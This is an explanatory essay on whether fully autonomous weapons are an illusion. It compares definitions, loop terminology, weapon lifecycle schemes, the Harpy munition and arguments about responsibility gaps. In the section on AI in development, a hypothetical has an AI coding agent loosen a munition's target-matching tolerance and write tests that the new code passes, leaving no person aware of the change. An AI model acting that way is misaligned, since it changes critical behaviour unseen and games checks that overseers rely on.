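# Whether fully autonomous weapons, with no human involvement at any stage, are an illusion

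## The claim and the two meanings of "fully autonomous"

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. A crew launches it towards a place where they expect enemy air defences. When its sensor picks up a radar signal that matches a stored description, the Harpy dives into the radar and explodes, without anyone approving the dive. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, groups Harpy-class munitions with the Phalanx gun that defends warships and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems. All of them can, under defined conditions, attack without a human firing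 each shot.

People were still involved with the Harpy at several stages. Engineers built its sensor and wrote the description of the radar, officials decided to buy it, a commander chose the area and the hour, and a crew launched it. Some engineers, philosophers and defence specialists conclude from this kind of involvement that a fully autonomous weapon, one with no human involvement anywhere in its life, is an illusion. They argue that people design, test, authorise and launch every weapon, and that armed forces, which depend on control, would not field a weapon whose risk they found unacceptable. Campaigners, meanwhile, describe fully autonomous weapons as an urgent danger and want a treaty against them. The two groups mostly mean different things by "fully autonomous".

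Diplomats have not settled the vocabulary either. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that United Nations talks on these weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and will continue until 2028. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, counted twelve definitions from states and international bodies. Three definitions are enough to show the problem.

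### Three definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which specialists cite as Directive 3000.09, has the most detailed definition. It describes an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "human" had been removed, but also that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the deletion changes less than it might seem to.

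Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on what "select" means. The Department of Defense contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a crew that fires a homing missile at a formation it has picked out is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the missile steers itself at the end of its flight and nobody can call it back. A crew that launches a Harpy against whatever radars of a certain type may be switched on has picked only a type, so by this test the weapon selects the targets. The directive does not cover mines.

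The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, gives a similar definition in its *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021), which describes these weapons as selecting and applying force to targets without human intervention. The next sentence adds that a person activates or launches the weapon, which then triggers its own strike in response to what its sensors detect, using a generalised "target profile" such as the heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The ICRC is concerned because the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

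The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) keeps this definition and clarifies what it covers. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to qualify. Mines qualify, as do some loitering munitions, close-in guns like the Phalanx, and active protection systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. The definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen, as well as software that helps people decide what to attack.

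The third definition comes from the campaign for a ban. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, used "fully autonomous weapons" as its central term for weapons that could select and engage targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch said that such weapons did not yet exist, though some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. It classed automatic defences against incoming munitions as precursors.

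The three definitions classify the Phalanx differently. Under the ICRC's, it is an autonomous weapon system, or at least has a mode that makes it one. Under the Pentagon's, it is an autonomous weapon system supervised by an operator. In 2012, Human Rights Watch considered a gun of this kind a precursor to weapons that did not yet exist. People who agree on everything the Phalanx does can therefore still disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons exist.

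The definitions all concern what a weapon does after activation, and this agreement matters more for the claim of illusion than any of their differences. The Pentagon's "further" and the ICRC's "after initial activation" imply that a person did something earlier. Human Rights Watch is less explicit, and one of its phrases, "without any human input or interaction", could suggest that no person is involved at any stage. But in the same report it asks whether the commander who deployed such a weapon, its programmer or its manufacturer should answer for an unlawful killing, and it urges states to review new weapons from the earliest stages of development. It therefore also assumes that people develop and deploy these weapons.

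### In, on and off the loop

Discussions of autonomy in weapons rely heavily on the idea of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves each attack. A person is on the loop if the weapon can attack by itself while that person watches and can stop it. A person who can neither approve nor stop an attack after launch is off the loop, which most American writers call "out of the loop". *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, quotes a United Nations panel on the war in Libya that used the phrase "fire, forget and find" for munitions that need no data link to their operator.

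The Congressional Research Service briefing *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches these positions to the Pentagon's categories. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous, "on the loop" to operator-supervised, and "off the loop" to what the briefing also calls "full autonomy".

The match is usable but rough. The homing missile from the earlier example counts as semi-autonomous, and so as "in the loop", although its crew give their approval before launch and can do nothing afterward. The directive treats on-the-loop weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon rather than a separate category. The labels also describe how a weapon is used more than the hardware itself, since the directive allows for systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

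A human on the loop can also have very little control. Human Rights Watch extended "fully autonomous" to weapons whose human supervision is so limited that the weapons are effectively off the loop. In support, it cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

All of this concerns the minutes or hours between a weapon's activation and its attack. US policy covers a longer period. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains does not mean keeping a person in the loop. The judgement covers how, when, where and why to employ the weapon. Someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy it, but it can then operate autonomously, so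 an attack can involve a good deal of human judgement with nobody in the loop. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo from January had apparently removed the requirement, though the Congressional Research Service still described it as in force in April.

### Engagement autonomy and whole-life autonomy

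"Fully autonomous" can mean two quite different things. In the narrower sense, engagement autonomy, no person intervenes between activation and attack. In the wider sense, whole-life autonomy, no person is involved at any stage of the weapon's lifecycle, from the decision to build it through design, testing, legal review, training, planning and use to its retirement.

A weapon with whole-life autonomy would also have engagement autonomy, since the attack is one of the stages. The reverse does not hold, because a Harpy has complete engagement autonomy from the moment it begins its search but no whole-life autonomy. Under the Dutch government's 2017 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, the weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention, after a human has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. The definition is consistent because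 the human decision comes before the period without human intervention.

Those who call fully autonomous weapons an illusion usually have the wider meaning in mind. Israel told the Geneva talks in 2018 that humans will always be the ones who use weapons, and it dismissed as science fiction any "imaginary visions where machines develop, create or activate themselves". It was denying autonomy at each stage of a weapon's life. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks to an international Red Cross conference, the researcher Conroy (2024) responded to the fear of weapons with minds of their own. Conroy said that no organisation wants uncontrollable weapons that it does not understand, and that the "machine minds" now in use are "all designed, developed, deployed and controlled by humans".

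No campaigner would dispute that people designed, developed and deployed the Harpy. But Conroy's fourth verb, "controlled", could mean two things. If it means that people set the terms on which the weapon attacks, it may well be true. If it means that a person governs each particular attack, it also denies engagement autonomy, and the first three verbs do nothing to support it. Much of the argument that fully autonomous weapons are an illusion relies on treating the first three verbs as evidence for the fourth.

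Campaigners, and the companies and officials they argue with, mostly mean engagement autonomy. The clearest recent case is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automatically pick and attack targets. It also offered to work with the department on research to make such weapons reliable, so it can't have meant weapons that no human had helped develop. Human Rights Watch reported the company's red line as covering weapons that would select and engage targets "with no human involvement", a phrase that sounds like whole-life autonomy out of context but here applies to selecting and engaging.

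Some uses of the phrase don't fit neatly into either meaning. Bareis and Bächle, in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, judge that fully autonomous weapons "completely beyond human control" are largely a conceptual possibility and not a military reality. They also observe that humans' role in these systems, and their chances to intervene, keep shrinking. Some governments, including China, Britain and France, have adopted definitions so strict that hardly any real weapon could meet them.

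Mixing up the two meanings can lead to mistakes in practice. Someone may show, correctly, that people design and launch every weapon, and then conclude that worries about fully autonomous weapons are confused, when those worries are about what happens after launch. Someone else may point to a weapon that attacks without approval and speak as though no human had anything to do with it.

### Four ways of being an illusion

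The word "illusion" is no more precise than "fully autonomous". Someone who uses the word could be making any of four claims, and evidence about one may not help assess another.

One is that the idea is incoherent. On this view, a weapon is something that somebody uses against somebody else. Without any people involved, what remains may be a hazard, like a rockslide, but it is not a weapon. Israel's "always" partly reflects this view, since no survey of existing weapons could support so strong a word. The claim is true if something must have a human user to be a weapon. It is false if someone can describe, without contradiction, a weapon that has no user, such as an armed drone that an automated factory designed, built and launched without anyone asking for it. A defender will reply that somebody built the factory, but whether such remote involvement counts is part of the dispute.

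A more modest claim is that the idea makes sense but no machine could achieve it. A system that completed every stage without human help would refute this claim, and proof that some stage needs a capacity no machine can have would establish it. Doubts about reliability are weaker than either claim. When Anthropic wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, it meant that present models could not do the job well, and it added that such weapons might yet prove critical for national defence.

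The prediction that no armed force would choose such a weapon, whatever machines can do, is a claim about institutions, and their conduct can test it. It would be false if even one armed force knowingly fielded a weapon after judging the loss of control unacceptable. It would gain support if forces kept rejecting such weapons when rivals stood to gain from having them. This test requires a definition of "unacceptable" that doesn't depend on what forces choose. If an acceptable risk is whatever risk a force accepts, the prediction can never fail and gives no guide to which weapons to expect. The kind of autonomy also matters. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the US military all seem to regard fully autonomous weapons as an inevitable part of future warfare. That is evidence against a prediction about engagement autonomy, but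 it has little bearing on one about autonomy across the whole lifecycle.

The remaining claim is that describing a weapon as "deciding" to attack presents a human act as the act of a machine. Israel said in 2018 that humans decide and that the weapons "are decided upon". The ICRC also maintains that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack is always a human one, even though it wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Yet its president had told an audience in 2021 that these weapons "fire themselves" after a person activates them (Defense One, 2021). Whether both statements can be true depends on how closely a person's decision must match a particular strike for the strike to count as that person's act. The claim is true if launching the weapon is always enough, but false if a strike can be nobody's act because no one intended it or could have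 foreseen it at launch.

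## Where people act in the life of a weapon

Those who call fully autonomous weapons an illusion can point to the many human acts behind every weapon now in service. Governments and engineers have listed these acts in some detail, mostly to show how people can stay in control of a weapon that attacks without their approval. The acts differ greatly in how much they determine about a later attack. For example, a sergeant who launches a weapon determines more about its strike than the minister who funded it.

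### The lifecycle schemes

In August 2018, Britain submitted an early scheme, "Human Machine Touchpoints", to the United Nations talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A touchpoint is a moment at which a person can shape what the weapon will do. The subtitle refers to "weapon development and targeting cycles", so the scheme covers both the years in which people make a weapon and the much shorter periods in which they choose targets for it. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will keeps the paper in its archive, *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

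The UK government still took this approach in its 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. It wants suitably qualified people to influence, direct or limit an autonomous weapon's behaviour at many points in its life. It rejects the idea that this moves accountability from the commander to the developers, whose job is to supply a weapon that the commander can rely on and so answer for.

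The states in the talks settled on a shorter list. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists six touchpoints, numbered from zero: political direction before development; research and development; testing and certification; deployment, training and command; use, including the power to abort; and assessment after use.

Australia's 2019 "system of control" has nine stages. Sanders (2024), in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, illustrates the idea with a soldier's rifle. Before the soldier fires, a government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have checked its performance, lawyers have confirmed that it meets legal standards, instructors have taught the soldier its limits, and commanders have set rules for when and how to use it. An autonomous weapon would pass through similar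 layers, from the government's strategic priorities to an evaluation after each action that informs the other stages. Sanders, a legal scholar and former army officer, concludes that if people make the right design choices and set the right limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Under the Australian scheme, engagement autonomy is thus acceptable because people are active at all the other stages.

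IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), from the standards body of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, also has nine stages, but it divides them differently:

1. decisions made before development starts
2. research and development
3. buying the system
4. testing it against its specification and its users' needs
5. training people and fitting the system to them
6. political and strategic decisions about its use
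7. command of the wider operation
8. use by units in the field
9. review, followed by reuse or retirement

Politicians are therefore involved twice, before anyone builds the weapon and again before anyone uses it. The stages can overlap, and an update can send a weapon back to testing. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers in Denmark compiled with 49 specialists, recommends practices for each stage. Some of the specialists said the project's definition of human agency seemed to be about the moment of use, yet most of their own suggestions were about the early stages.

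The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), a Dutch government initiative, insists most strongly on starting early. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) calls for legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage of development, both in the system and in the armed forces that use it. For nuclear decision-making, it does not rely on good design alone and proposes red lines on the involvement of AI.

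All of these schemes prescribe what a careful defence ministry should do and, to a large extent, describe what well-resourced ones already do. Sanders calls Australia's system a reframing of existing procedures, which makes it easy to adopt, but also easy to adopt superficially, without setting anything aside for the problems that autonomy adds. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, urged the US Department of Defense to adopt a comprehensive lifecycle framework, so he did not think it already had an adequate one.

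Researchers have also run a small test of the British version. For *It Takes a Village* (2020), a team at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge interviewed experts from several organisations as if for a parliamentary inquiry into a civilian death involving an autonomous weapon. The experts sometimes contradicted one another about what such systems would be like and how to hold people accountable for them. A scheme can have a person at every stage on paper even though those people disagree about what each of them is responsible for.

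### The Harpy from political decision to approval

The Harpy began with a political decision to pay for a munition that would destroy enemy radars. Officials and officers then had to write requirements. Judging by the finished weapon, they must have decided that it would attack radars, wait for a target to start transmitting, and dive without anyone's approval. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026), published on the international law blog Opinio Juris, makes the general point that organisations set a system's goals long before engineers begin coding, and go on to define its acceptable risks and the division of work between people and machines. Leaving human approval out of the Harpy's attack was a human choice of this kind. But the people who made it could not know where, in which war or against whose radar anyone would use the weapon.

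When researchers and engineers chose the Harpy's sensors, they determined what the weapon could detect. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, those sensors cannot target people directly. This limit applies even if a commander forgets about it. But the Harpy also cannot detect a school beside the target radar or technicians inside the radar. Planners can't make up for this with better orders, so they can only keep the weapon away from places where the missing information would matter.

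Next, someone has to define a target in terms of what the sensor detects. In *Target profiles*, Moyes (2019) divides what happens after activation into three steps, none of which involves a person. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, an analysis of the data determines what the weapon does, and the weapon applies force if there is a match with the target profile. For a Harpy, analysts have to collect the signals of enemy radars and engineers turn them into stored descriptions. Their work determines which signals will set off a dive, but not which objects will send them, so the description also fits a radar of the same model bought by a neutral neighbour.

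A newer weapon might recognise targets with a machine-learning model, in which case the corresponding decisions are how to choose and label the training data. People make those decisions, but the training process sets the boundary between target and non-target, and nobody writes it down. An engineer can look up which signals a Harpy will accept as an enemy radar, but has to test a trained model to find out what it will accept as a target, and will learn only about the kinds of cases that somebody thought to test. The AutoPractices toolkit recommends that developers record the limits and biases of the data and make sure that others read and understand the record.

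Programmers decide many smaller matters, such as how closely a signal must match the stored description, and what the aircraft should do if the radar goes silent during the dive or if fuel runs low before any radar has appeared. Generals and ministers may never learn of these decisions, which usually make no difference but in some attacks will determine what the weapon hits.

Testers then choose the situations in which to try the weapon, and officials decide how much failure they will accept. Sanders contrasts this with testing a bullet, which measures how often it strikes the target within a certain distance. For an autonomous weapon, testers must check whether the software correctly identifies the objects it may strike, and whether it can abort when something else comes within range of the blast. A Harpy could not pass the second test, because its seeker detects only objects that transmit.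 People must therefore either accept it without that ability or restrict where it may be used.

The legal weapons review is one place to set such a restriction. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Britain has, and it reviews foreign weapons even when another country has already done so. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes the process Britain would follow if it wanted to buy the Harpy. A military lawyer outside the army, navy and air force chains of command would lead the review, and a second lawyer would also have to sign it. They would advise the ministry when it committed funds to the capability, when it committed to this weapon, and when the weapon entered service. They would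 study test results, including those from live firings or computer models, and ask the procurement team to confirm that the lawyers had understood the technology. They could record limits on use, for instance that no one may launch a Harpy towards an area with civilian radars similar to its targets. Any change in the weapon or its use would lead to another review.

This procedure is serious, but it has some weaknesses. The lawyers depend on the procurement team for much of their technical knowledge. When troops need a weapon urgently, the first advice may be oral, with the full version given later. Even a slow and thorough review covers the weapon's use in general, so lawyers can rule out whole classes of attack but have no particular attack to approve.

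A minister or senior official then approves the weapon for service. In the United States, some autonomous weapons must first pass an extra senior review. Approval makes the Harpy available to commanders, within any limits the lawyers recorded, but someone must still decide to deploy one.

### From training to retirement

Instructors decide what crews will understand about the weapon. A crew that has learned that a Harpy matches radar signals but cannot tell whose radar it has found will use it differently from a crew that believes it "finds enemy air defences". AutoPractices also recommends training people to recognise when a system is not working as planned. With a fire-and-forget weapon like the Harpy, crews can use this skill only before launch.

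If a war begins, political leaders decide what the force may do, and senior officers turn those decisions into rules of engagement and targeting directives. These might forbid Harpy launches near a border, or require a higher commander's permission. They further narrow the range of possible attacks but still don't address any particular attack.

The officer who plans the mission is the first person in the sequence to think about an actual attack. Suppose intelligence reports place an enemy radar unit somewhere in a valley. The officer chooses the area, the hour and the number of munitions, and checks what else is in the valley. Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response?*, found much the same factors in Britain's papers: the target profile, the duration and location of the weapon's operation, and the number of times it can apply force. *Human-Machine Interfaces*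 (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, adds interaction with the weapon during use, which a Harpy does not allow. Whether setting the other factors amounts to control is a separate dispute. Setting them does not determine which radar will transmit, from exactly where, or what will be next to it when it does.

The crew can still delay or refuse the launch if something looks wrong. Once the Harpy is in the air, they have no further part in the attack.

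After the attack, analysts try to establish what the weapon hit. AutoPractices suggests collecting data during use, as the black boxes on airliners do, but a munition that explodes on its target destroys any record it has not already sent. The force may learn little more than that a radar stopped transmitting. The feedback loop in Australia's scheme depends on people at the earlier stages learning from the attack, and this lack of data limits what they can learn.

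Eventually someone has to decide whether to keep the Harpy, update its stored descriptions of radars or retire it. Armies replace their radars, and old models pass into other hands, so a description that was sound at the time of the legal review can become dangerous if no one updates it.

The Hoover Institution essay argues from this sequence that human control is greatest during political decisions and early research and smallest at the time of use, so investigators should look for responsibility across the whole lifecycle. Its model is aviation, where investigators use logs after a crash to work back to whoever supplied a faulty component or gave the pilot too little training. This argument has some merit, because the people who chose a radar seeker shaped every strike a Harpy will make. But they knew the least about any one strike. Later in the lifecycle, people know more about the particular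 attack but can change less about the weapon, and no one can find out what is standing beside the radar until after the crew has launched.

### The stages that AI now performs

So far the designers, testers and planners have all been people. AI now does part of the work at several of these stages.

Developers already use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, to write code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on the people who supervise such agents. Experienced developers tend to trust an agent to follow its plan, and to assume that code is correct if it passes unit tests, which are automatic checks of small parts of a program. They also become distant from the code they have to review, which makes even simple faults hard to find and fix. These developers were not building weapons, and a weapons programme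 may have layers of testing that commercial software lacks, so the findings may not fully apply, but there is no obvious reason to expect weapons developers to avoid the same habits.

A hypothetical case shows how this affects the claim that people design every weapon. An engineer asks an agent to improve the signal matching in a munition like the Harpy. The agent loosens the tolerance so that the munition will recognise more enemy radars, and writes tests, which the new code passes. The engineer looks at the results and approves the change. One person commissioned and accepted the work, but no person chose the new tolerance, and possibly nobody knows it has changed.

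Testing may be where AI can help most. SERC's *AI4SE 2024 Report* (2025) describes a workshop in Virginia where almost 200 people, drawn about equally from government, industry and universities, discussed AI in systems engineering. One theme was the use of AI tools for verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. This shows interest in these tools more than routine use of them. Software can generate far more combinations of radars, terrain and weather than testers could write by hand. But if one model writes both the code and the tests, the same mistake can enter both, and passing the tests then proves little. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that testers cannot list every sequence of actions open to an agent, because people build agents to be flexible. That would be a serious problem for a weapon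 with an agent on board, though it hardly matters for a Harpy, which can do very few things.

*Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, reported that Britain was rapidly integrating machine learning into its military targeting processes in 2026. The Ministry of Defence also gave £100 million to a taskforce for rapid AI development, which ministers exempted from standard financial and procedural controls. It replaced its AI ethics panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group". Drone Wars is a critic of these programmes, but the exemptions matter whether or not one shares its view, because many of Britain's own human touchpoints are procedures. Ministers cannot waive the legal review in this way, because a treaty requires it, but they could leave the reviewers with less time and less paperwork.

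In *Losing the Loop*, written for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) see a wider shift from AI tools that analyse to systems that increasingly direct and generate, which changes where people make decisions and how fast. In the Harpy mission, such a system might read the intelligence reports and propose the valley, the hour and the number of munitions. The officer would then choose among plans instead of drawing one up, and a hurried officer might approve one without learning what else was in the valley.

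In all of these cases people have moved further from the attack, but they are still involved in the lifecycle. They still set the task and accept the result. A weapon with whole-life autonomy would not need people to do either at any stage, and no case here comes near that. Some stages would also be harder to hand over than others. A machine can produce code, tests and mission plans, but political direction, legal review and approval are exercises of authority. An AI model can draft the legal advice, but the state still needs an official with the power to sign it. A government could stop requiring a signature, though that would itself be a human decision and probably a conspicuous one.

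Automation does more to weaken a different inference, that the people involved in a weapon's life understand it. Somebody understood the weapon's code, test cases and mission plans, at least at the time, if people produced them, but perhaps nobody did if people only commissioned and accepted them. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its human supervisors get, and the less ready they are to step in. Testers and planners could lose their skills in the same way as operators. A defence ministry could therefore keep people at all nine stages while they understood less and less about the weapon.

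### Whether early involvement comes too soon

Critics object that most of the people involved act too early to matter legally, even if they understand every stage perfectly. The law of war governs particular attacks, and forbids any whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Sanders notes that this comparison depends on the military situation, the time, the location and the surroundings. Two radars of the same model, one in a desert and one in a hospital car park, fit the same stored description. The engineer who wrote that description could not have weighed the harm against the advantage in either case.

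Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapon reviews, has made this point repeatedly. Its *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) called for control over individual attacks, and its *Shifting definitions* (2018) asked Britain to explain how people would keep control over applying force "to targets in particular places and at particular points in time". *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, likewise considers a human role necessary in decisions to use force in specific attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) apply the objection even to commanders, criticising the Dutch idea of a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while planning, as too permissive. But they also think some stricter proposals go too far,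 because no single formula will suit every weapon and every use.

Each side can find support in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, on precautions in attack. It places several of the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so judgement exercised in advance plainly counts. It also obliges forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who learned that a school bus had stopped beside the radar could not call off a Harpy that was already circling. In 2018 the UN Group of Governmental Experts left room for such weapons by noting that human responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation where the law made that necessary, but only as far as this was possible or feasible.

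Defenders of the lifecycle approach reply that they never meant an engineer's judgement to replace a commander's. The UK government holds the trained operators and commanders accountable once a weapon is deployed. Russia similarly said in 2019 that the person who plans the operation decides whether and how to use the weapon, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment, and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) adds that the machine need not assess whether a target is a military objective if people do so and the weapon then behaves as they expect.

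On this view, the early stages matter because they help keep the commander's judgement correct until the strike. According to Sanders, a control at the programming or deployment stage can prevent a weapon from striking when nobody can adequately assess the factors that determine proportionality. For the Harpy, lawyers might forbid launches towards towns, engineers might make the aircraft ditch itself after an hour, and the commander might choose a stretch of empty coast where every radar is military. Within those bounds, whether a strike is lawful doesn't depend on where the radar turns up, so it does no harm for the commander to decide this in advance.

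This answer works well for the empty coast, but less well as the surroundings become more varied and the wait longer. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, but the shell usually lands before much has changed. A Harpy may dive long after launch, at a radar on a truck that has since driven into a village. A smaller area or a shorter flight would help, but better software would not, because the sensor cannot detect the village. On most missions, the commander has to choose the area and the flight time. The earlier stages can rule attacks out, but the one or two people who plan and order the launch still have to judge whether a particular strike is acceptable.

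How much that judgement covers depends on what counts as one attack. If the attack is the launch of a Harpy into a valley, the commander judged it at the proper time, but if it is the Harpy's later dive, the commander judged it beforehand and without some of the relevant facts. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* pressed the British government to say what autonomous weapons imply for the idea of an "individual attack", and to support human control over every such attack. The definition makes little difference for a single munition with an hour's fuel, but it matters much more for a hundred munitions that search a province for a week. If their launch counts as the attack, a commander could meet the duty to judge it with one decision, made before anyone had seen anything the munitions would hit.

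## The argument that a weapon's acts are always human acts

Whether a commander has judged a Harpy's dive in advance depends partly on whose act the dive is. One answer is that it can only be a human act, because the Harpy has no will of its own. The military ethicist Michael Robillard defends a version of this answer in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017). He argues that an autonomous weapon is either a human institution in physical form or a genuine agent, and that critics have been attacking an incoherent mixture of the two, a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them.

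Robillard was responding to the argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon did, and to the argument that a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, even if it kills the right people.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when no person can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful harm. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives the example of an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The AI knows the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when there was no pilot.

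The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience may make choices they did not predict or encourage. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow thinks a commander can be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts responsibility for shells that land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and a court would be punishing the officer for a decision the machine made.

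Sparrow argues that we can hold the machine itself responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* is more open to blaming machines. It proposes that robots will need "machine guilt", an internal state that makes them correct themselves after a mistake, much as guilt does in people.

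Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths it causes. Killing enemies without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin and denies their families the explanation they deserve. There would also be nobody to prosecute for war crimes. Sparrow allows for occasional accidents in which no one is at fault, but objects to a type of weapon that typically leaves no one responsible.

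This gap arises only at a certain level of autonomy. Sparrow says that fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, so a Harpy would not create the gap. It arises with machines that resemble child soldiers. A child can choose whom to shoot, so the adults who sent the child do not fully control the killing, but the child does not understand enough to be fully responsible for it. Sparrow expects machines to reach this middle range and finds it hard to imagine them rising above it.

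### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two further objections in 2015. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains the one about codifiability. Designers would have to program the weapon to reproduce human moral judgement, which they could do only if someone could reduce that judgement to a complete list of principles. Several moral philosophers argue that nobody can. The objection applies better to a machine that follows written instructions than to one that learns from examples, since nobody has to write down the rules that a learned model uses. However, such a model may not have learned anything like moral judgement.

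Their objection about reasons would hold even if the machine always chose correctly. They argue that acting for a reason requires an attitude such as belief or desire, and that something that runs on algorithms cannot have one. A weapon could therefore attack exactly the people a conscientious soldier would attack and still do so for no reason. They consider this a serious objection to such weapons, but one that could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

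Robillard sees the same assumption in both arguments, that the machine makes the decision. Sparrow excuses the commander because the machine decided. Purves and colleagues fault the machine's reasons, which makes sense only if those are the reasons that count. Yet they all deny that the machine could be held responsible for its decision.

### Robillard's argument in steps

Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, gives a short version of the reply. It amounts to this:

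1. An autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not. Such an agent can guide itself by moral reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests.
2. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible for what it does in proportion to its autonomy, like any other agent who contributed to the harm.
3. If it is not an agent, it makes no decisions of its own. What looks like its decision comes from the people who designed, programmed and deployed it.
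4. Those people are responsible to the extent that they knew, or should have known, about the harm and could have acted otherwise.
5. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, morally no different from any other unforeseeable malfunction of military equipment.
6. Therefore no weapon can make genuine decisions and yet create a special gap in responsibility.
7. Autonomous weapons are not in fact agents of this kind.
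8. Therefore what they do is what people do through them.

Robillard's reply to Sparrow needs only the first six steps. Robillard's best-known conclusion, that there are "no killer robots, just us", also depends on the seventh. Robillard is less sure of that step and concedes that something about a machine's learning algorithms could make its decisions truly its own. In that case, people would owe the machine moral consideration, and reprogramming it or sending it to war could be seriously wrong.

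A thought experiment supports the claim that a weapon without agency only carries out human decisions. In The New York Times' *The 'Killer Robots' Are Us* (2018), Robillard imagines a group of people who carry out a killer robot's program by hand. If the software raises a special moral problem, this group should raise it too, and Robillard asks whether critics would also want to ban such an army. On this view, an autonomous weapon is a set of institutional plans run on a computer.

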